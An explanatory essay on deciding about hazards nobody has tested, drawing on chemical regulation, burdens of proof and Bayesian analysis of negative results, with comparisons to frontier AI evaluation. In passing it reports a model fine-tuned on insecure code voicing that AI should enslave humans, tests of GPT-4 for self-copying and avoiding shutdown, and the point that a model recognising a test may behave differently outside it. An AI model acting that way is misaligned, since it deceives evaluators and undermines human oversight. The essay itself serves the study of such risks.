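# Unassessed hazards: how to decide when no safety evidence exists

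## What an unassessed hazard is

An unassessed hazard is a possible hazard for which nobody has done a relevant test or study. It is easy to confuse with a hazard that someone looked for and did not find, because neither has any recorded harm. Chemical regulators have struggled with this confusion for about fifty years. It is now also a problem for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because a company may want to release a finished model before anyone has checked for every dangerous capability it might have.

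Caprolactam is the raw material of nylon 6. *Caprolactam* (1999), a review by a working group of the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, covers experiments in which researchers fed the chemical to mice and rats and saw no increase in tumours. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) lists another product, which has no public name, as number 939-407-1. Its entry in ECHA's *Notified classification and labelling according to CLP criteria* has no cancer classification, and the stated reason is "data lacking".

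Neither product has a record of causing cancer, though number 939-407-1 has other hazards on record, including damage to fertility. Someone could accurately summarise each file as "no known cancer hazard". A buyer who reads those summaries cannot tell from them that toxicologists looked for tumours in one case and that the companies had no cancer data in the other.

In 1998, Karen Florini, a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, complained that the US legal system had failed to separate chemicals "known to be safe" from "those that simply haven't been tested". Her remark comes from the Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*, which announced a six-year testing programme agreed with the Clinton administration and the chemical industry. Roe, Pease and colleagues (1997) had randomly sampled 100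 high-volume chemicals that regulators were already watching. For 71 of them, the public record did not contain even the minimum set of health screening tests. They wrote that a lack of assurance is not proof of harm but "only proof of ignorance".

A hazard is a property or capability that could cause harm under some conditions of exposure or use. Risk is the probability and severity of harm from that hazard under actual exposure or use. Concentrated acid in a locked cabinet is a serious hazard but poses little risk. IARC (2019) treats this distinction as fundamental in the preamble to its cancer evaluations. It identifies cancer hazards even where the risk looks low, partly because exposure levels in many populations are unknown. If nobody has tested for a hazard, an estimate of its risk has to rest on something other than direct evidence.

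### Five states of knowledge

"Tested" and "untested" are too coarse. For a given product and a given hazard, there are at least five positions one can be in.

Someone may have tested for the hazard and found it. Ethylene oxide damages DNA, and IARC classifies it as a human carcinogen. In AI, Richard Fang and colleagues in 2024 gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 the public descriptions of a set of known software vulnerabilities, and the agent exploited most of them. People may know about a hazard and still not act on it. A 2023 consensus statement, *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions*, says there was evidence in the 1930s that PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, harmed workers, but industry kept using them widely until the late 1970s.

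Someone may also have tested the product well and found it benign. Caprolactam is the standard example among chemicals, at least for cancer. IARC requires well-conducted studies in both sexes of at least two species before it concludes that animal evidence suggests a lack of carcinogenicity, and it limits that conclusion to the species, tumour sites, ages and doses studied. "Benign" is therefore always shorthand for a limited finding. The caprolactam working group had no data on people, and it noted some liver toxicity in rats at high doses and chromosome damage in human cells in the laboratory.

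AI has no example quite as clear as that. The nearest may be the Alignment Research Center's 2023 test of GPT-4. The nonprofit tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and found it ineffective at all three. But the testers had early versions of the model and did not train it further for the task, so it is debatable whether they tested it *well*.

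Tests can also leave the question open. AIHA's *IARC Classifies Six Substances*, a notice from an association of workplace health specialists, reports that an IARC working group reviewed six substances and judged five possibly carcinogenic and the sixth, β-picoline, "not classifiable". Similarly, Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4 did not establish that the model could give people with basic technical training serious help in making biological or chemical weapons, but the company could not rule this out either. It released the model in May 2025 with stricter safeguards.

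People have identified other hazards but never tested for them. Cancer is one such hazard for number 939-407-1, as far as its entry shows. Among the high-volume chemicals that Roe and colleagues sampled, 63% had no cancer test in the public record, 67% had no test for damage to the nervous system and 86% had none for damage to the immune system, although it is well known that chemicals can cause all three kinds of harm. An AI example is the effect on a child of growing up for ten years with a chatbot companion built on a large language model. Parents and psychologists have raised this concern, but such companions have not existed for ten years, so nobody can have studied the full ten years.

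Finally, nobody may have thought of the hazard. Examples can only come from the past, because naming a hazard moves it into one of the other states. Starting in 1994, companies in South Korea sold disinfectants for humidifier water. The ingredients did not count as acutely toxic by the usual measure, the dose that kills half of the test animals, and they had caused no trouble in disposable hand towels. But a humidifier sprays its contents into the air that people breathe. According to *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, none of the developers seriously considered the possible consequences of not knowing the lethal concentration in air. That concentration turned out to be extremely low, and the products fatally damaged people's lungs.

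A similar case occurred in AI research in early 2025, without casualties. While working on a different question, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. They discovered by accident that the model then gave hostile answers on subjects unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humans.

The term "unassessed hazard" covers both hazards that people have identified but not tested and hazards that nobody has thought of. They need different remedies, because a regulator can order an existing test, such as one for cancer, but cannot order a test for a hazard nobody has thought of. The humidifier case doesn't fit neatly into either group. Toxicologists knew how to measure inhalation toxicity, but the people making the product did not think of it.

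One product can be in several of these states at once. ECHA's entry for number 939-407-1 has a positive finding for harm to reproduction. For mutations in reproductive cells, the entry gives the reason for no classification as "data conclusive but not sufficient for classification", meaning that data existed but did not justify a warning. For cancer and allergy of the airways the reason is "data lacking", and for corrosion of metals it is "hazard class not assessed". Calling this substance either "tested" or "untested" would be misleading. The same is true of an AI model that specialists have tested for months on hacking but not at all on something else.

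### How records lose the difference

The entry gives these separate reasons because EU law requires them. Under *Article 40* (reachonline.eu), a company that has classified a substance for some hazards but not others must indicate whether each gap is due to a lack of data, inconclusive data, or conclusive data that fall short of a classification. Britain kept the clause after it left the EU (*GB notification database*, 2020). Complying takes little work, since companies only have to record the reason for each gap. But the rule covers only substances classified for at least one hazard, and the label elements in the entry for 939-407-1 don't mention the missing cancer data, so a worker who sees only the label can't tell why no cancer hazard is listed. Rudén and Hansson (2009), in *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*, urged the EU to go further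 by reporting missing data systematically and treating the lack of data as a basis for managing risk.

IARC, by contrast, used to separate agents it could not classify (Group 3) from agents that were probably not carcinogenic (Group 4), but no longer does. In *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately into Group 4*, Smith and Perfetti (2019) counted 499 agents in Group 3 and only one, caprolactam, in Group 4.

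IARC instead folded Group 4 into Group 3. Its *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) gives two reasons. First, IARC reviews only agents that people encounter and that are already suspected of being harmful, so there is nearly always some evidence pointing towards harm. Second, showing from human studies that an agent poses no cancer hazard would require knowing that the studies had covered every susceptible population, every circumstance of exposure and every kind of cancer, which the advisers thought nearly impossible in practice.

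That is a good argument against promising safety, but a weaker one for putting a well-studied chemical and a barely studied one under the same heading. IARC seems to have seen the problem, because its working groups are now allowed, but not required, to add a sentence saying that an agent is well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. The preamble also warns that Group 3 is not a finding of safety and often means that there are large gaps in the research, but anyone who looks up only the group number will see neither the added sentence nor this warning.

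Evidence can also exist without reaching the people who need it. In January 2014, about 10,000 gallons of coal-processing chemicals, mainly one called MCHM, spilled into the Elk River in West Virginia, which supplied water to about 300,000 people. *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* recounts that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) looked for toxicity data and found only the manufacturer's safety data sheet. A toxicologist quoted in *Mysteries Persist Surrounding West Virginia Chemical Spill*, a report by the radio station WFDD, described the sheet's entries as largely "data not available". The manufacturer had done further oral toxicity studies in the 1990s, but Denison (2014), an Environmental Defense Fund scientist, pointed out that even the 2011 version of the sheet did not mention them. As a result, the officials who had to decide whether people could drink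 the water saw almost no sign that MCHM had been tested, though it had been, barely.

It also turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared. The US National Toxicology Program ran a year of studies on rodents, fish, worms and cells, and reported in NTP's *West Virginia Chemical Spill* that exposure at or below the CDC's screening level for drinking water was not likely to be associated with any known health effect. A chemical with no safety record can turn out to be harmful, as the humidifier disinfectants did, or less dangerous than feared, as this one did.

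### Defaults and burdens of proof

Someone still has to decide what to do when no safety evidence exists. A default is the assumption or decision that applies until evidence displaces it. Under an evidentiary default, an activity may proceed until someone produces evidence of harm. Under a precautionary default, it may not proceed, or may proceed only with safeguards, until someone produces evidence of safety. A company with no cancer data on its product may therefore sell it under an evidentiary default but may have to keep it off the market under a precautionary one.

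A default settles what happens in the meantime, but not who has to address the missing evidence. Lawyers split "the burden of proof" in two. The burden of production is the duty to supply evidence on a question. The burden of persuasion falls on the party that loses if the evidence leaves the question undecided. The same party need not carry both, though people often assume it does.

In US pesticide law, for example, a company needs a registration from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a pesticide. Under the rules in eCFR's *The Hearings*, from the online edition of federal regulations, the side that wants to cancel a registration must go first and present an affirmative case, so it has the burden of production. Whoever defends the registration has the burden of persuasion. If the agency presents a rat study that shows tumours, the manufacturer presents one that does not,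 and the judge cannot choose between them, the manufacturer loses. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (1976), made the same point in a case about suspending chlordane and heptachlor, saying that the head of the EPA does not have to establish that the product is unsafe.

This rule is very protective when there is already some worrying evidence against a pesticide, but it may do much less for an unassessed hazard. If nobody has run the rat study, the side that wants the cancellation has no affirmative case on cancer to present, and the manufacturer may never have to persuade anyone that the pesticide is safe. (An applicant contesting the denial of a new registration, by contrast, carries both burdens.) It therefore matters who must pay for the first study, as well as who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Proposals that AI developers should write safety cases would put both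 duties on the developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Why chemicals are the main comparison

Among industries that have had to make decisions about things they had not tested, chemicals offer the most useful comparison for AI. Legislators have tried both allowing and restricting untested chemicals by default, across tens of thousands of substances, and the results can be counted. For decades US law let most industrial chemicals onto the market without requiring safety tests first. According to *Better Living Through Chemicals (Regulation?)* (2014), a law review article written before Congress amended the law in 2016, about 85,000 commercial chemicals were registered for use in the United States, of which the EPA had tested only 200 and restricted fewer than a dozen. In 2006 the EU adopted nearly the opposite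 approach with REACH, its main chemicals regulation. Rudén and Hansson explain that under REACH a company must register a substance to make or import more than a metric ton of it per year. AI has no comparable record because the most capable models are few and recent, and their developers replace them within months.

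## What missing test results tell us

A negative test result makes a hazard less likely, while a missing result usually leaves its probability unchanged. Bayes' rule gives the exact reduction from a negative result, which depends mainly on the test's power, the probability that it detects a hazard when one exists.

### Bayes' rule for a negative result

Let H stand for "the chemical has the hazard" and N for "the test came back negative". Then:

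P(H | N) = P(N | H) × P(H) / [P(N | H) × P(H) + P(N | not H) × P(not H)]

- P(H) is the prior probability, meaning how likely the hazard was before anyone saw the result. P(not H) is 1 − P(H).
- P(N | H) is the probability of a negative result if the hazard is there. It equals 1 minus the power.
- P(N | not H) is the probability of a negative result if the hazard is absent. It equals 1 minus the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless chemicals that the test wrongly flags.
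- P(H | N) is the posterior probability, meaning how likely the hazard is after a negative result.

In an invented example, a chemical has a 10% prior probability of causing cancer, and the test has a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Of 1,000 such chemicals, 100 would be carcinogens and 900 would not. The test would miss 20 of the carcinogens and correctly clear 855 of the others, giving 875 negative results. A chemical that tests negative therefore has a probability of 20 in 875, or about 2.3%, of being a carcinogen.

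| Power of the test | Carcinogens that test negative | Harmless chemicals that test negative | Probability of the hazard after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 20% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| No test | – | – | stays at 10% |

A laboratory would report "negative" for each of the first three rows. At 20% power, that result is very weak evidence that a chemical is not a carcinogen, and at 5% power it is no evidence, because the test flags carcinogens no more often than it flags harmless chemicals.

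The false-positive rate matters much less when the result is negative. If it rose from 5% to 50%, a negative result from the test with 80% power would still lower the probability to 4.3%, but a positive result would raise the probability to only 15%, rather than 64%.

This difference bears on a dispute about the standard cancer test in rodents, which usually starts several weeks after the animals are born and lasts two years. Huff, Jacobson and Davis (2008), in *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens*, proposed starting in the womb and continuing for 30 months or until the animals die naturally, to miss fewer carcinogens. Manuppello and Willett (2008), in *Longer Rodent Bioassay Fails to Address 2-Year Bioassay's Flaws*, replied on behalf of an animal-rights group that older animals develop more tumours anyway and that false positives are already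 the bigger problem. Of more than 500 substances that the US National Toxicology Program had tested, 259 showed evidence of causing cancer in at least one group of animals, but the programme classified only 89 as known or probable human carcinogens. Some of the others may be off that list because nobody has studied them in people. Both sides could be right, in which case a longer test might make negative results more reassuring and positive ones less informative.

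### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

In odds form, the same rule is that the odds of the hazard after a negative result equal the odds before it multiplied by (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate). If the power is close to 100%, this fraction is close to zero and the negative result nearly rules the hazard out. If the power is no higher than the false-positive rate, the negative result gives no reason to think the hazard less likely. A lack of evidence therefore counts against a hazard only to the extent that a search would have found it.

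Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. If he looks and sees none, a visit from a bear becomes less likely. If he never looks, he learns nothing, because he will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. He also learns nothing if he looks but shares the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks. Similarly, Stephens argues that if nobody has looked for a drug's harmful side effects, there is not even slight evidence that it has none.

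An essay on the website Read the Sequences explains that the prior is a weighted average of the two possible posteriors. In the invented example, 12.5% of the chemicals test positive, with a posterior of 64%, and 87.5% test negative, with a posterior of 2.3%, which averages to the prior of 10%. Anyone who would be alarmed by a positive result therefore cannot dismiss the test in advance, because a negative result must be at least a little reassuring.

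Elliott Sober, an American philosopher of science, charitably reads the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to mean that absence of evidence is typically not *much* evidence of absence. He also warns against describing an observation only by what was missing from it. If small fish can escape through a net, a catch of only large fish is just as likely in a lake where half the fish are small as in one where none are. Someone who knows more than "no small fish", such as how wide the holes were, has to use the fuller description. With caprolactam, "no increase in tumours" is accurate, but an estimate of its overall risk should also include the other kinds of damage that the reviewers noted.

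### Arguments from ignorance

Philosophers call it an argument from ignorance when someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it true, or true because nobody has proved it false. Textbooks usually list this as a fallacy, but the philosopher Douglas Walton disagreed. In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) imagines that the FBI investigates a man called Bob thoroughly and finds no evidence that he is a Soviet spy. It is then reasonable to conclude, tentatively, that he isn't one. Walton wondered whether this counts as an argument from ignorance, since the investigators learn something about Bob from a careful investigation.

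According to Stephens, Walton later held that the argument also needs the premise that we would have evidence for the claim if it were true. In Bayesian terms, this premise amounts to a power of 100%. Stephens objects that it is never strictly true when the evidence is probabilistic. Evidence about chemicals and AI models nearly always is, so it makes more sense to ask how high the power was than whether the premise holds.

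*Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002), a conference paper on Walton's work, discusses one of his examples, the argument that the fungicide quintozene doesn't harm people because nobody has ever proved that it does. Walton accepts this argument because scientists had done experiments. But the same premise would also be true of a fungicide that nobody had ever tested. Tuzet (2015) makes the same distinction, warning against confusing an absence of evidence with the negative evidence that a test provides.

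Some of Walton's other examples involve no search. Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded, and Walton thinks it reasonable for him to presume that it is. A criminal court finds a defendant not guilty because the prosecution has failed to prove guilt. A customer says that a dry cleaner lost her dress, but she has no receipt and the cleaner's books show no record of it, so the judge rules for the cleaner. Walton explains the verdict by the customer's burden of proof. It would have been a fallacy for her to argue that the cleaner's inability to prove otherwise meant she must have left the dress there.

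*Conceptualizing fallacies* objects that Walton uses two standards. He accepts some arguments because positive knowledge supports them and others because a mistake would have bad consequences, but gives no rule for when each standard applies. The paper contrasts him with the Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who hold that every argument from ignorance is a fallacy. On their view, an acquittal isn't an exception, because the court concludes only that nobody has proved the defendant guilty.

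The objection seems right, and it matters for untested products. Larry has learned nothing about the gun. He handles it carefully because a mistake could kill someone and being careful takes almost no effort. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* likewise holds that some arguments from ignorance are sound even when we would not have known if the claim were true. But these arguments support a decision without changing the probability of the hazard. A company that defends an untested product by saying there is no evidence of harm may be correct that the law puts the burden of proof on someone else, but it has given no reason to think the product is harmless.

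### Weak and strong negative results

Medical studies often have low power, meaning little chance of detecting a real effect, and people often misread their results. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the British statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) complain that doctors call a clinical trial "negative" when it shows no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Usually the trial has only failed to produce evidence of a difference. They cite a review of 71 such trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, of which only 30% had enough patients to give a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness.

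Their worst example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial's researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about. At the conventional threshold for significance, a trial also produces a false positive about 5% of the time when the treatments don't differ, so the negative result carried almost no information, as in the third row of the table. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

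Small studies that each find no significant effect can reveal one when pooled. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five found a significant effect. Pooled together, the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Doctors had been slow to recognize this benefit because most of the individual trials looked negative. Pooling small safety studies could likewise reveal a hazard that each had missed.

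When someone says there is no evidence that A causes B, Altman and Bland recommend first asking whether there is any information at all. If there is, they recommend looking for the estimated size of the effect and its range of uncertainty. Their examples included pesticide residues in drinking water and the possible spread of BSE, or mad cow disease, from cattle. In March 1996, seven months after their note appeared, the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people.

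*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes better ways to report a negative finding. One is an equivalence test, in which researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter and then check whether their data rule out an effect that large. This suits safety questions well because regulators rarely need to know that a harm is exactly zero.

Negative results can still be useful evidence. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* covers 43 that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015. On average they were strong evidence that the treatment had no effect, although the strength varied a lot and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence. A search that finds nothing can also be convincing. After some researchers linked a virus called XMRV to chronic fatigue syndrome, William Switzer and colleagues examined samples without knowing which came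 from patients, and reported no evidence of infection. A virologist reviewing the controversy in *A cautionary tale of virus and disease* thought their paper's title too modest and called the result "firm evidence of absence".

### The rule of three

Sometimes a test consists of many repetitions of the same trial, and the harmful event never happens. Suppose the risk in each trial is p. The probability that n independent trials all pass without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on the risk is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

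(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p. So p is approximately 3/n, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials with no events, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true risk were 1%, 300 trials would produce no events only about one time in twenty. The rule does not mean that the risk is 1%, or by itself that there is a 95% probability that the risk is lower.

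Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for more than 30 trials, though even at 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact answer of 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a risk as high as 0.4% or as high as 12%. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on a single such series.

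The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that each carries the same risk, and that someone would notice the event if it happened. For the bound to apply to later use, the trials must also resemble that use. Three hundred rats from one inbred strain may all resist a chemical for the same genetic reason. Similarly, 300 runs of an AI model on the same prompt may all fail because of a flaw in that prompt, and a better prompt might succeed at once. In both cases the number of independent trials is effectively much smaller than 300. An AI model that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it.

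The rule of three also doesn't account for any prior knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a hypothetical new dye for medical scans. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients given the new one have no reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old dye. But if the new dye were exactly as risky as the old one, the chance of no reactions in 167 patients would still be 78%, so this result hardly helps a doctor choose between them.

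Winkler and colleagues would instead start from a prior centred on the old dye's risk, with a 95% probability that the new dye's risk is less than five times as high. After the 167 patients, they would be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. With weaker or stronger priors centred on the same value, this limit varies considerably but never exceeds 0.4%. These estimates and the 1.8% figure use the same patients, so the difference comes entirely from assuming that the new dye resembles the old one. That assumption is reasonable if the new dye is a close chemical relative of the old one, but much less so if it is a new kind of substance.

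They also warn that a cautious bound can backfire. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%. The cautious bound overstated the false-positive rate, which made the disorder look less likely.

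### Whether "not tested" is itself a clue

So far a missing test has left the probability at 10%. That is correct only if hazardous and harmless chemicals are equally likely to go untested. If they aren't, the lack of a test is evidence and can replace N in Bayes' rule.

Suppose testers pick suspicious chemicals first, and so test 60% of the carcinogens but only 20% of the rest. Of the original 1,000 chemicals, 40 carcinogens and 720 harmless ones stay untested, and the probability that an untested chemical is a carcinogen falls to 5.3%. Now suppose owners avoid tests they expect to fail, so that 20% of the carcinogens and 60% of the rest are tested. The untested group then contains 80 carcinogens and 360 harmless chemicals, and the probability rises to 18%.

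Testers sometimes start with chemicals they already suspect. *Comprehensive interpretation of in vitro micronucleus test results for 292 chemicals* reports tests for genetic damage on chemicals that researchers chose partly because their structure suggested they might cause it, or because earlier studies had looked into it. IARC also reviews only agents that someone already suspects, so an agent it has never reviewed is probably a little less worrying, on average, than one it has. This selection also makes it risky to generalise from tested chemicals to untested ones. More than half of the substances in the National Toxicology Program's rodent tests showed some evidence of causing cancer, but if the programme favoured suspicious substances, the share among untested chemicals would be lower.

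The evidence that owners avoid tests is less direct. *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world* describes how the drug industry helped to evaluate new cancer tests. Companies worried that these would flag even more drugs than the long-term mouse studies did. Of the 21 compounds selected, 15 were not human carcinogens, so the evaluation was better suited to finding false alarms than missed carcinogens. This shows that companies cared how many positives a test would produce. Companies can also have commercial and legal reasons to leave a drug untested when they expect bad news, but this example doesn't show that any company did so.

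How much to read into a missing test depends on what the owner knew and how easy the test was. A company cannot selectively avoid testing for a hazard it never thought of, which seems to have been the situation with the Korean humidifier disinfectants. A missing test is more suspicious if it is cheap and standard and the company has run it on all its other products. If no method for the test exists, an outsider can learn nothing about the product from its absence. In most cases nobody knows the real rates of selection, and the two effects can partly cancel out, so it seems sensible to stay near the original 10% unless there is a specific reason to move.

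"Not tested" may also mean only that someone looked for a test and didn't find one. *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, a review published in November 2026, separates three statements that writers often merge: that a search identified no study, that a particular study did not report a result, and that nobody has yet made a measurement that is possible in principle. The officials who dealt with the West Virginia spill could accurately have made only the first statement about much of MCHM's toxicity, because the manufacturer had studies that were not listed on its safety sheet.

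### Years of use without reported harm

Manufacturers often defend an untested product by pointing out that people have used it for years without any reported harm. Those years of use are a kind of test, and they have a power like any other test. For harm to show up, the product must have had time to cause it, and someone must notice it, trace it to the product and report it. Suppose the product would certainly have caused harm by now if it were hazardous, but there is only a 50% chance that anyone would notice the harm and then a 20% chance that anyone would trace and report it. The power is 10%. With the same prior and false-positive rate as before, years of use without reported harm lower the probability of the hazard from 10% to 9.5%.

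A clean record is much stronger evidence against some harms than others. If a cleaning product burned skin on contact, users would know at once what had hurt them, so a few years without complaints would be good evidence that it doesn't. The same record would be almost no evidence against a cancer that appears decades later and has many other causes. The Korean disinfectants had a clean record in hand towels, but people don't inhale hand towels, so that record was almost no evidence that the disinfectants were safe for the lungs. Even after the humidifier products went on sale, the Korean health authorities took about 17 years, until 2011, to trace the lung injuries to them.

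*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone who reads that a treatment produced no adverse events ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Voluntary reporting is not very thorough. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests that drug-safety analysts also try multiplying the number of observed cases by up to ten to allow for under-reporting. This multiplier is a rough allowance, not a measured rate, and it doesn't help when there are no cases, because the result is still zero. In that case, one can correct the rule of three instead. If people report only one in ten events, 300 users without a report provide about as much evidence as 30 closely observed users, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%.

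This may be why companies should not use voluntary reports to state how common a side effect is, under the official guidance described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For a side effect that never appeared in the clinical trials, they should instead apply the rule of three to the number of trial patients. This can make some side effects look more common than they are.

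A follow-up study of methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller, had more power because its researchers looked specifically for liver problems in a defined group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to study 1,250 patients, so that finding no liver problems would put the upper bound on their rate at 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases anyway, since some people develop liver problems whatever they take, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not taken the drug. Some illness is likewise expected among the users of any product. If thousands of people have used one for years and the manufacturer has no reports of even common illnesses among them, the most likely explanation is that nobody has been collecting reports.

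A lack of reported problems with an AI model is also stronger evidence about some hazards than others. Programmers soon notice and complain if a model writes code that doesn't run. Someone who used the model to help plan an attack would have good reason to hide it, so a year without known cases is much weaker evidence about that hazard.

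## Estimating the risk of something untested

In an invented example, we can assume that a chemical has a 10% chance of causing cancer, but for a real untested chemical, someone has to estimate that probability and how potent the chemical would be if it did cause cancer. In chapter 6 of the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), a review of risk assessment that the EPA commissioned, a committee of scientists proposed a way to estimate both. The committee pointed out that the EPA was in effect already using an unstated estimate of zero for untested chemicals.

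### Missing defaults

Every risk assessment has gaps in its data, and the EPA fills many of them with explicit defaults. For example, assessors following the agency's guidelines presume that a chemical that causes tumours in rats could cause cancer in people. A missing default is an unstated assumption that fills such a gap. The term dates from 1994, when the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* warned that the EPA needed principles for choosing its defaults and for adding new ones where they were missing.

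The 2009 committee compared missing defaults to analysts' habit of treating two variables as independent when they know nothing about how the variables are related. This may be reasonable, but it means assuming that the correlation is exactly zero, when it could be anything from −1 to 1.

The committee found several such assumptions in the EPA's cancer assessments. The agency calculated no risk from exposure in the womb, although it acknowledged the concern. With few exceptions, it also assumed that all adults are equally susceptible to carcinogens whose risk rises in proportion to the dose.

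The committee's main example was the untested-chemical assumption. If a chemical has no adequate studies in people or animals, EPA assessors typically classify it as having "inadequate information to assess carcinogenic potential". They then don't estimate its potency, the increase in the lifetime probability of cancer for each unit of daily dose. Assessors calculate cancer risk by multiplying potency by dose, so a chemical without a potency estimate adds nothing to the calculated total. The committee concluded that the EPA's programmes for air, drinking water and hazardous waste treated such chemicals as if they posed no risk worth regulating, with only a few exceptions, such as chemicals that resemble dioxin.

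A lack of money or legal authority may justify leaving an untested chemical unregulated, but it doesn't make zero a good estimate of the risk. The zero causes trouble mainly when someone uses it in a calculation, such as adding up the risks at a contaminated site or comparing two chemicals.

### From a reference class to an estimate

The committee proposed replacing the unstated zero with an explicit distribution, meaning a range of possible potencies with a probability for each. The distribution would come from a reference class, a group of similar chemicals that toxicologists have already tested. An assessor would build it in four steps:

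1. Start with the potencies of all the chemicals that toxicologists have tested for cancer, including the share with zero potency, and treat the untested chemical as a random draw from this group.
2. Narrow the group by chemical structure. The EPA already sorts new chemicals by structure when it reviews them.
3. Narrow it further with short-term tests. Chemicals that poison animals at low doses also tend to be more potent carcinogens, so even the dose that kills half of the test animals is informative.
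4. If the chemical closely resembles some well-studied ones, estimate its potency from those. Regulators already do this for dioxin-like compounds, by rating the toxicity of each against that of the best-studied dioxin.

In *Default and Inference Options*, Wilson (1998) had described similar reasoning a decade earlier as something scientists already do. To predict how people will respond to a chemical that no one has encountered, scientists first consider how people respond to closely similar chemicals, then adjust for the results of animal tests. The similar chemicals are the reference class that provides the prior, and each test result updates it by Bayes' rule.

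Suppose that 60% of the chemicals in a reference class have zero potency, 30% have a potency of 0.001 and 10% have a potency of 0.1. The units are per mg/kg/day. At low doses, risk is proportional to dose, so at 0.001 mg/kg/day a chemical with a potency of 0.1 would add a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. The expected potency of an untested chemical is the average, weighted by the size of each group:

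(0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0103

If people take in 0.001 mg/kg/day, the expected lifetime risk is 0.0103 × 0.001, or about 1 in 100,000. The unstated default gives zero.

Nearly all of the expected risk comes from the 10% of chemicals with high potency. If a million people took in this dose for life, there would be a 60% chance of no cancers from the chemical, a 30% chance of about one, and a 10% chance of about 100. Zero is therefore the most likely number, but always assuming zero would badly underestimate the risk for one chemical in ten.

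Suppose a short-term test flags 80% of the high-potency chemicals, 40% of the low-potency ones and 10% of those with zero potency. A negative result would cut the expected risk by about 70%, and a positive one would triple it.

| Evidence about the chemical | Zero potency | Potency of 0.001 | Potency of 0.1 | Expected lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class only | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
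| Negative short-term test | 73% | 24% | 3% | 1 in 340,000 |
| Positive short-term test | 23% | 46% | 31% | 1 in 32,000 |

Small risks like these can add up. Suppose that people living near a hazardous waste site take in 20 untested chemicals from this reference class, each at the same dose. The combined expected risk is about 1 in 5,000, and if the chemicals' potencies are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one is highly potent. The EPA generally accepts risks between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 at sites in its Superfund clean-up programme. The untested chemicals alone would exceed that limit, but an assessor who followed the unstated default would leave all of them out of the assessment.

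### Limits of the method

If testers have favoured suspicious chemicals, the reference class will overstate the risk of an untested one. Partly for this reason, the committee wanted assessors to use data to estimate the share of chemicals with zero potency. If only 3% of untested chemicals in the example had high potency and 67% had none, the expected risk would fall to about 1 in 300,000, a third of the original estimate.

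The committee also thought regulators might have enough data to build distributions for cancer and a few other harms, but not for many of the most worrying ones, such as damage to the developing brain, the immune system or reproduction. It estimated that a full system would take 10 to 20 years of work on data and methods. If the EPA had to set priorities, the committee suggested looking first at chemicals where regulation could change exposure a lot, such as likely substitutes for restricted ones.

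Before any narrowing, every untested chemical gets the same estimate, so an assessor could use it to compare an untested chemical with a tested one, but not to choose between two untested ones.

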